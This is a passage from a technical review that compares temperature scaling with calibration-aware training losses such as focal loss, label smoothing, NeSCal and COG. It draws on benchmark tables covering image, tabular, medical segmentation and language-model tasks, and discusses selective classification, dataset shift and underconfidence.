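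Temperature scaling also narrowed the differences in ECE between losses on the four CIFAR networks. The gap between the highest and lowest ECE on each network was 2.2 to 6.3 points before scaling and 0.5 to 1.1 points after it. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, label smoothing had the lowest ECE of the eight losses before scaling (1.4 points, against 5.9 for cross-entropy). After scaling, it had the highest, at 2.5 points, and cross-entropy had the lowest, at 1.6. Label smoothing's ECE could rise because the fitted temperature minimises NLL, not ECE. On Helena, scaling raised cross-entropy's ECE from 1.4 points to 2.2 while slightly improving its NLL.

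### Accuracy in the same comparison

Once scaling has removed most of the calibration error, differences in NLL mostly reflect how well the networks separate the classes. Accuracy measures part of that ability:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Focal | Label smoothing | Margin-based | MMCE | MDCA | Soft AvUC | NeSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.7% | 94.2% | 94.6% | 93.9% | 93.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
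| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 76.4% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 76.8% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 75.9% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 64.5% |
| Jannis | 70.5% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
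| Covertype | 90.4% | 89.2% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.4% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 76.9% | 79.5% | 83.2% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 76.5% | 77.7% | 77.2% |

On Helena and two sets of Amazon reviews, no loss differed from cross-entropy by more than 0.4 points.

The largest gains in NLL after scaling generally came with gains in accuracy, as with both kinds of smoothing on 20 Newsgroups and NeSCal on CIFAR-100. But refinement depends on more than accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, label smoothing had the highest accuracy by a small margin, but nearly the worst NLL even after scaling, because its probabilities were less informative.

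### How NeSCal works

NeSCal penalises a network for giving different predictions to examples that it treats as similar. Training begins with ordinary cross-entropy. At a chosen epoch, the algorithm takes the activations of the second-to-last layer for every training example and links each example to its ten nearest neighbours. It keeps these links for the rest of training and minimises

cross-entropy + λ · average of JS(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all linked pairs

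JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two lists of probabilities from their midpoint. It is zero when the predictions agree. The weight λ declines to zero by the end of training. On the CIFAR networks, the penalty added less than 1% to the training time.

The penalty doesn't use labels, so it can't tell which of two neighbours has the better prediction. Horowitz and Gal work out when averaging helps anyway. Let aᵢ be the true chance that prediction i is right, and let eᵢ be its confidence minus aᵢ. If two neighbours have the same predicted class, replacing both confidences with their average lowers the expected sum of squared errors exactly when

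(aᵢ − aⱼ)² < E[(eᵢ − eⱼ)²]

where the expectation is over repeated training runs.

Averaging confidences across neighbours reduces errors that differ between them, but not overconfidence that they share. Suppose the true chances for two neighbours are 80% and 84%, and one run gives confidences of 95% and 75%. Averaging gives both predictions 85%, which cuts the errors from +15 and −9 points to +5 and +1. If the confidences are instead 95% and 99%, both errors are +15, and averaging makes them slightly worse overall, at +17 and +13. Temperature scaling reduces shared overconfidence but not the differences between neighbours, so the two methods should work well together.

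The results partly support this. After scaling, NeSCal had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in all eleven settings, and the lowest of the eight losses in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. On the two CIFAR ResNet-50s, its NLL was about 6% below that of the next best loss. Elsewhere its lead was often negligible, as on the CIFAR-10 wide ResNet, where it beat focal loss by 0.0002. On 20 Newsgroups, its NLL was much higher than that of either kind of smoothing.

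Horowitz and Gal linked examples at random on three datasets, with the penalty rescaled to its usual size, and found almost no improvement over cross-entropy. The benefit therefore depends on which examples the penalty links, and general smoothing wouldn't explain that.

### The rule for choosing settings

Horowitz and Gal selected by NLL because strong smoothing can lower ECE while making predictions less informative. In an appendix, they selected by ECE instead. Across the eleven settings, this lowered NeSCal's test ECE by 0.85 points on average but raised its NLL by 0.017. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 4.0 points to 2.5, but NLL rose from 0.803 to 0.871, nearly as high as with cross-entropy. The other losses showed similar trade-offs. Several of their inventors had tuned them for calibration, so selecting by NLL probably makes the losses' uncorrected ECE look worse than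 in the original papers.

A more serious problem is that checkpoints were selected by their NLL before scaling. When a network is trained with cross-entropy, its NLL starts to rise while its accuracy is still improving, so this rule tends to select a checkpoint too early. The ResNet-50 selected this way had an accuracy of 93.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.0% for Mukhoti's fully trained network, which had a longer schedule. Losses that restrain confidence delay the rise in NLL, so the rule may select a later, more accurate checkpoint for them.

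The strongest cross-entropy baseline would use the checkpoint with the lowest NLL after temperature scaling, as Berta and colleagues recommend. Horowitz and Gal don't include this baseline, so their results may overstate what NeSCal and focal loss add. Unequal tuning could have a similar effect. On CIFAR-100, they chose from 35 combinations of settings for NeSCal, four for focal loss and two for label smoothing.

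### Which losses help a network flag its mistakes?

In selective classification, a program answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the remaining cases to a person. How well this works depends on the order of the confidences, not their size. A network that gives every right answer 60% confidence and every wrong one 55% is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values separates all its mistakes from its right answers.

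Temperature scaling barely changes the order of predictions by confidence. It can't change the order when there are only two classes, but it occasionally does when there are more, because confidence depends on all the logits. Suppose there are four classes. One prediction's top logit is 1 above the second and far above the other two, while another prediction's top logit is 2.2 above all three others. Their confidences are 73% and 75%, but at a temperature of 2 they become 62% and 50%, which reverses their order.

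Two measures describe the order. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The area under the risk–coverage curve is the average error rate as the program answers a growing share of cases, starting with the most confident. Lower is better, and the measure also rewards accuracy. Horowitz and Gal report these results for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100:

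| Loss | AUROC | AUROC after scaling | Average error | Average error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.877 | 0.877 | 6.13% | 6.12% |
| Focal loss | 0.869 | 0.869 | 5.75% | 5.74% |
| Label smoothing | 0.874 | 0.874 | 5.30% | 5.31% |
| Margin-based smoothing | 0.875 | 0.874 | 6.02% | 6.04% |
| MMCE | 0.876 | 0.876 | 6.50% | 6.49% |
| MDCA | 0.876 | 0.876 | 6.25% | 6.24% |
| Soft AvUC | 0.878 | 0.878 | 6.29% | 6.29% |
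| NeSCal | 0.883 | 0.882 | 5.48% | 5.51% |

Temperature scaling changed almost nothing. Focal loss had the lowest AUROC, but its higher accuracy helped give it a lower average error than cross-entropy. On Tiny ImageNet, where focal loss was less accurate than cross-entropy, it was worse on both measures. Soft AvUC barely improved AUROC here, although it is designed to reward separating right answers from wrong ones.

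The most visible harm came from margin-based smoothing on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. Its AUROC was 0.900, compared with 0.928 for focal loss and 0.939 for NeSCal. Its average error was 1.12%, against roughly 0.66% for cross-entropy, although it was slightly more accurate when it answered every case. The cap on logit gaps is a plausible cause because it pushes easy examples towards the same confidence, which makes confident mistakes harder to distinguish from them.

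Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary label smoothing can widen a wrong class's lead, so it might make a network relatively more confident in its mistakes. The results above are mixed on this point, since label smoothing had a slightly lower AUROC than cross-entropy but the lowest average error of all eight losses.

NeSCal improved both measures over cross-entropy on all five image networks. For the two ResNet-50s on CIFAR, the average error fell by about 14% to 16%. This would help a user who wants to pass doubtful cases to a person, and temperature scaling couldn't provide the same improvement.

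### When there are no held-out data

Temperature scaling needs held-out labels. Wang and colleagues found that small validation sets were enough for a low ECE, but some users may want to train on every label they have, or may need a separate correction for each of many tasks.

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, propose training the correction together with the network. Their method, COG, divides the parameters into a calibrator, θ_cal, and the rest of the network, θ_net. Both follow the gradient of the same cross-entropy L on the same training batch, but the calibrator takes smaller steps:

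θ_cal ← θ_cal − λ_c · ∇L and θ_net ← θ_net − λ_f · ∇L, with λ_c < λ_f

The calibrator can be a temperature or an added layer. In the simplest version, it is the network's own last layer, so the only change from ordinary training is a lower learning rate there. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet this way and report:

| Training | SVHN: accuracy | NLL | CIFAR-10: accuracy | NLL | CIFAR-100: accuracy | NLL |
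|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.8% | 0.32 | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Cross-entropy, then temperature scaling | 95.8% | 0.19 | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Label smoothing | 96.0% | 0.23 | 90.1% | 0.43 | 65.8% | 1.58 |
| COG, last layer | 95.8% | 0.16 | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

COG matched or beat temperature scaling on NLL without needing held-out data to fit a correction. However, its large gain on CIFAR-100 was over a weak baseline. Horowitz and Gal's smaller ResNet-50, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, did better than COG on both accuracy (75.3%) and NLL (0.88 before any correction).

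COG also can't work the way temperature scaling does. Its calibrator learns only from training examples, so the lower learning rate can slow the growth of the logits but can't match confidence to accuracy on new data. COG probably acts as a regulariser, which would explain the five-point rise in accuracy on CIFAR-100. Wang and Zhang's method of freezing the top layers early also limits how much those layers learn.

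A test with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 supports this reading. With a temperature as its calibrator, COG had an NLL of 0.81, the same as cross-entropy. Fitting a temperature to held-out data instead lowered NLL to 0.76. With the last layer as its calibrator, COG also reached 0.76, and accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.0%.

COG has a more practical advantage when one network has many outputs. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a network to predict 40 attributes of faces, which would ordinarily require 40 temperatures. COG with the last layer raised average accuracy from 89.9% to 90.8% and lowered NLL from 0.23 to 0.21, while separate temperatures gave an NLL of 0.24.

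A lack of held-out data is a fairly weak argument for most calibration losses, because tuning them normally requires labelled validation data that could also be used to fit a temperature. The strength of the loss, set by γ, α or λ, has to suit the network, and COG's second learning rate also needs tuning. Anyone without validation data has to rely on a default strength, which could reduce overconfidence on a dataset like CIFAR-100 but cause severe underconfidence on one like Covertype.

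## Do the results hold beyond small image benchmarks?

Calibration losses also lower calibration error on corrupted images and medical scans. On medical scans, they sometimes lower it more than temperature scaling does. There is less evidence for fine-tuned pretrained models, and it is more mixed. If such a model is already underconfident, a loss that lowers confidence makes its calibration worse.

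### When the test images change

If the inputs change after practitioners fit a temperature on ordinary data, accuracy usually falls more than confidence, so the temperature is too low. In the three-class example, a temperature of 1.92 lowers confidence from 96.5% to 80%, which matches the test accuracy. Suppose blurring the images lowers accuracy to 60% while the logits stay the same size. The network is then overconfident by 20 points, and correcting this would take a temperature of about 3.6. The original temperature still helps, because the gap would be 36.5 points without it.

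In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison of how reliable uncertainty estimates remain when the data change. Mukhoti and colleagues cite it as evidence that temperature scaling fails in that setting.

A calibration loss does not automatically do better here. If focal loss brings confidence to 80% on ordinary images, the network will still be overconfident by the same 20 points on the blurred ones, unless training has also made its logits smaller on degraded images.

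The effect of a fitted temperature under shift also depends on whether the network was overconfident to begin with. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet images and tested them on ImageNet-V2 and the much harder ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The temperatures improved the calibration of an older ResNet and vision transformer on both shifted sets. But they raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A, and EVA's even on ImageNet-V2. ConvNeXt and EVA were underconfident on ordinary images, so the fitted temperatures had raised their confidence.

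Horowitz and Gal tested eight losses on images with up to 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. These are averages over their five image networks, without temperature scaling:

| Loss | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.0 | 20.5 | 2.51 | 53.1% |
| Focal loss | 1.9 | 12.5 | 2.20 | 52.9% |
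| Label smoothing | 3.0 | 15.5 | 2.23 | 53.0% |
| Margin-based smoothing | 2.9 | 16.9 | 2.25 | 53.2% |
| MMCE | 4.0 | 16.8 | 2.34 | 52.4% |
| MDCA | 5.0 | 20.7 | 2.52 | 52.6% |
| Soft AvUC | 4.9 | 20.5 | 2.50 | 53.1% |
| NeSCal | 3.1 | 17.4 | 2.29 | 54.2% |

Focal loss lowered ECE by 3 points on ordinary images and by 8 on corrupted ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so most of this improvement must come from lower confidence, which temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 also provides. Horowitz and Gal don't report results on corrupted images after temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the 8-point improvement would remain.

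The best loss also depended on the measure and the dataset. NeSCal, the paper's penalty on differences between similar examples, had the highest accuracy on four of the five networks but a much higher ECE than focal loss. On Tiny ImageNet, focal loss had the lowest ECE but reduced accuracy from 24.7% to 22.5%. MMCE nearly halved ECE on the two CIFAR-10 networks but barely changed it on the two CIFAR-100 networks.

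### Detecting unfamiliar images

A network may also receive images that belong to none of its classes. It can't be right about them, but high uncertainty would at least allow a program to set them aside. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this in 2020 with networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how often an unfamiliar image received a higher-entropy prediction than a familiar one (the AUROC). The unfamiliar images were either house numbers from SVHN or CIFAR-10 images with severe noise:

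| Unfamiliar images and network | Cross-entropy | Brier score | MMCE | Label smoothing | Focal loss, γ = 3 | Focal loss, per-example rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-110 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| House numbers, wide ResNet | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Noisy images, ResNet-110 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Noisy images, wide ResNet | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

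One of the two versions of focal loss ranked first in every row. Temperature scaling never changed a result by more than 0.03, because it mostly preserves the order of the predictions. Better detection would therefore be a benefit that temperature scaling can't provide.

However, the largest gain depends on one weak baseline. With cross-entropy, the ResNet-110 scored 0.62 on house numbers and the wide ResNet scored 0.97, so focal loss had much more room to improve the ResNet-110.

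Horowitz and Gal repeated the house-number test with their own networks, using confidence instead of entropy. Focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on both CIFAR-10 networks (0.90 against 0.94, and 0.87 against 0.90) but better on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 (0.81 against 0.75). None of the losses they tested beat cross-entropy on all five networks, so focal loss may improve detection in some networks, but not reliably.

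### Mislabelled training data

Horowitz and Gal also trained on CIFAR-100 after corrupting 20% or 40% of the labels at random. They compared only cross-entropy and NeSCal, with the settings they had chosen on clean data:

| Network and share of noisy labels | Cross-entropy: accuracy | ECE | NLL | NeSCal: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 20% | 68.2% | 6.4 | 1.25 | 67.6% | 4.3 | 1.31 |
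| ResNet-50, 40% | 61.0% | 16.0 | 1.71 | 57.0% | 9.7 | 1.92 |
| Wide ResNet, 20% | 70.2% | 2.9 | 1.17 | 70.4% | 1.7 | 1.15 |
| Wide ResNet, 40% | 64.4% | 9.6 | 1.52 | 61.7% | 4.9 | 1.62 |

NeSCal improved ECE in all four cases but improved accuracy and NLL in only one, so reporting only ECE would have made the results look like a clear success. With 40% noise, NeSCal lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by four points.

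A simulation in the same paper compares NeSCal with temperature scaling when the true probabilities are known. In one version, half the classes had noisy labels, and the network's confidence was too high in some regions and too low in others, which a single temperature can't correct. NeSCal had a lower calibration error than the best of 47 temperatures at every noise level above zero, although Horowitz and Gal chose that temperature on the test data. In the other version, some classes lay closer together, and the confidence errors all went in the same direction. NeSCal did worse there than both the best temperature and plain cross-entropy.

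### Medical image segmentation

An estimate of a classifier's accuracy from a batch of 128 images has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. A segmentation network makes far more predictions, one for every pixel or, in a three-dimensional scan, every voxel, so a block of 100 × 100 × 100 voxels gives a million. If these were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.04 points. Predictions for neighbouring voxels tend to be right or wrong together, so the real figure is higher, but a single scan can still give a useful estimate.

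Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, compute a calibration penalty separately for each image. They sort the voxels into M = 20 bins by the predicted probability of a class, and repeat this for each of the C classes. The penalty is the average calibration error,

ACE = (1/CM) Σ |o − e|, summed over all classes and bins

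where e is the average predicted probability in a bin and o is the share of its voxels that belong to the class.

Unlike ECE, ACE gives every bin the same weight. Suppose 98% of a scan's voxels are obvious background in one bin with a gap of 0.1 points, and the remaining 2% are spread over 19 bins with gaps of 15 points. ECE is about 0.4 points, while ACE is 14.3. The uncertain voxels often lie at the edge of an organ or tumour, where a doctor is most likely to need the probabilities.

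The baseline loss was cross-entropy plus Dice loss, which directly rewards a high Dice score and tends to cause overconfidence. Barfoot and colleagues added the penalty with equal weight in two versions, one with ordinary "hard" bins and one with soft bins. Each cell gives the Dice score, followed by the ACE in points, both averaged over scans:

| Dataset | Baseline | Temperature scaling | Penalty, hard bins | Penalty, soft bins |
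|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (heart) | 87.1 / 13.6 | 87.1 / 10.2 | 87.0 / 10.1 | 86.4 / 7.3 |
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 88.3 / 10.7 | 88.3 / 9.3 | 88.1 / 10.3 | 87.9 / 8.7 |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | 90.5 / 14.6 | 90.5 / 13.5 | 90.5 / 13.2 | 88.8 / 10.2 |
| KiTS (kidney tumours) | 85.9 / 17.1 | 85.9 / 14.5 | 86.3 / 13.1 | 86.0 / 10.9 |

Hard bins gave roughly the same calibration as temperature scaling and left the Dice score almost unchanged. Soft bins gave an ACE 6% to 28% lower than temperature scaling did across all four datasets, but lowered the Dice score by 0.7 points on average. Most of that drop came from the brain scans. These results are better evidence for a calibration penalty than most of the classification results, because the penalty beat temperature scaling on several datasets with only a modest drop in Dice score.

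The comparison favours the penalty, however, because the penalty trains the network on the measure used in the test. ECE improved less, with no significant reduction on AMOS or KiTS. Barfoot and colleagues fitted the temperature by minimising cross-entropy over all voxels, most of which are background. The fitting may also have stopped too early, because they made one pass over the validation data with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, and Adam typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step.

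A stronger penalty reduced accuracy more, as in classification. On the heart scans, Barfoot and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10, and ACE kept falling as the weight rose. With hard bins, the Dice score dropped noticeably only at the largest weight, but with soft bins it fell markedly from a weight of 1 upwards. Using more soft bins also lowered the Dice score. Barfoot and colleagues suggest that soft bins smooth the probabilities more strongly, which reduces overconfidence but also blurs the boundaries between regions.

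The penalty is less reliable when a class is missing from the scan, because it softens probabilities that should be close to zero. Cysts are one of the classes in KiTS, and more than half of the test scans contain none. Soft bins gave a higher ECE than the baseline over the whole KiTS test set, but better calibration than the baseline or hard bins on scans with every class.

### Fine-tuning pretrained models

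Direct evidence on the standard calibration losses is thin here. Akturk and colleagues compared temperature scaling with other training methods on Qwen2-7B, but did not include focal loss or label smoothing. One of the methods was IB-EDL, an evidential loss that trains the model to report how much evidence it has for each answer, with little evidence giving nearly equal probabilities. Another was BLoB, a Bayesian version of LoRA. The results on six sets of multiple-choice questions were:

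| Dataset | Cross-entropy: accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | IB-EDL: accuracy | ECE | BLoB: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 86.6% | 13.1 | 4.4 | 86.3% | 4.9 | 86.3% | 12.3 |
| ARC-E | 95.1% | 4.7 | 1.5 | 95.2% | 3.9 | 94.9% | 5.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.3% | 14.4 | 3.5 | 85.4% | 5.6 | 86.6% | 2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 90.2% | 9.6 | 4.1 | 90.8% | 9.4 | 91.8% | 2.7 |
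| RACE | 91.9% | 5.6 | 2.7 | 91.9% | 3.8 | 91.6% | 2.2 |
| SciQ | 95.0% | 4.8 | 3.1 | 95.0% | 2.9 | 95.4% | 1.6 |

The evidential loss barely affected accuracy, but temperature scaling gave a lower ECE on five of the six datasets. BLoB had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on four datasets and a lower NLL on five. But on ARC-C it left the model almost as overconfident as cross-entropy did, with an NLL of 1.35 against 0.50 after temperature scaling. Training can evidently calibrate language models better than temperature scaling, but neither method did so on every dataset.

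Temperature scaling is probably still practical for these models when held-out labels are scarce. Akturk and colleagues also combined the large model with a smaller one by fitting a scale for each model's logits. Refitting the two scales on a fifth of the validation data hardly changed the test NLL on five datasets. The exception was ARC-C, where a fifth of the data was only about 60 questions.

Horowitz and Gal did test the standard losses on a pretrained language model, but only on a small classifier placed on top of it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text encoder, froze it, and trained the classifier to predict ratings from Amazon reviews. Each cell gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling:

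| Loss | Five classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 8.1 / 4.8 | 3.1 / 2.7 |
| Focal loss | 10.6 / 5.2 | 13.1 / 1.9 |
| Label smoothing | 5.5 / 5.6 | 4.2 / 3.3 |
| Margin-based smoothing | 8.0 / 4.9 | 2.6 / 2.7 |
| MMCE | 7.5 / 4.1 | 0.9 / 1.0 |
| MDCA | 8.8 / 4.5 | 2.9 / 2.3 |
| Soft AvUC | 7.8 / 4.8 | 2.6 / 2.7 |
| NeSCal | 8.4 / 4.8 | 3.8 / 2.0 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for every loss, which fits the earlier finding that losses affect accuracy mainly through the features. On the two-class task, MMCE without any correction had a lower NLL (0.203) than cross-entropy with the best of five corrections (0.211). Focal loss raised ECE on both tasks, and by 10 points on the two-class task, where its effect on confidence is strongest.

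Models that match images with text are often adapted by prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains a few vectors that replace words in the text prompt. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports ECEs of 5.6 points in one test and 17.0 in another for prompts tuned with focal loss, so the loss didn't reliably give good calibration. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes temperature scaling and a penalty among its baselines on eleven benchmarks, and tests them on classes not used for tuning. This is a difficult test for temperature scaling because a temperature fitted on the tuned classes may not suit new ones.

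Temperature scaling can also be less effective after fine-tuning. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned image models on medical data, temperature scaling worked about as well on skin images as on ordinary photographs, but it helped less on breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. More complex corrections were even less reliable than temperature scaling.

### When the model is already underconfident

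Focal loss, label smoothing and entropy penalties lower confidence whether or not it is too high. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, roughly the figures for ConvNeXt on ImageNet. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical strength of label smoothing. A strength of 0.1 lowers high probabilities by about a tenth, so average confidence would fall to about 69%, and the gap between accuracy and confidence would grow from 9 points to 17. In a two-class problem, focal loss with γ = 1 shrinks the logits by a factor of about 1.8, which would lower 77% confidence to 66% and widen the gap to 20 points.

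*How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) tested the image-text model CLIP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a range of temperatures. Without fine-tuning, CLIP's ECE improved at a temperature of about 0.5, which raises confidence, and worsened rapidly at higher temperatures as the model became underconfident. A loss that shrinks the logits would move such a model's confidence in the wrong direction. Versions with tuned prompts changed little at temperatures below 1 but also became worse calibrated above it. Versions fine-tuned with LoRA or a similar method had the lowest ECE, which stayed stable over a wide range of temperatures.

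A calibration penalty computed on held-out examples could raise an underconfident model's confidence, but a temperature below 1 does so without retraining.
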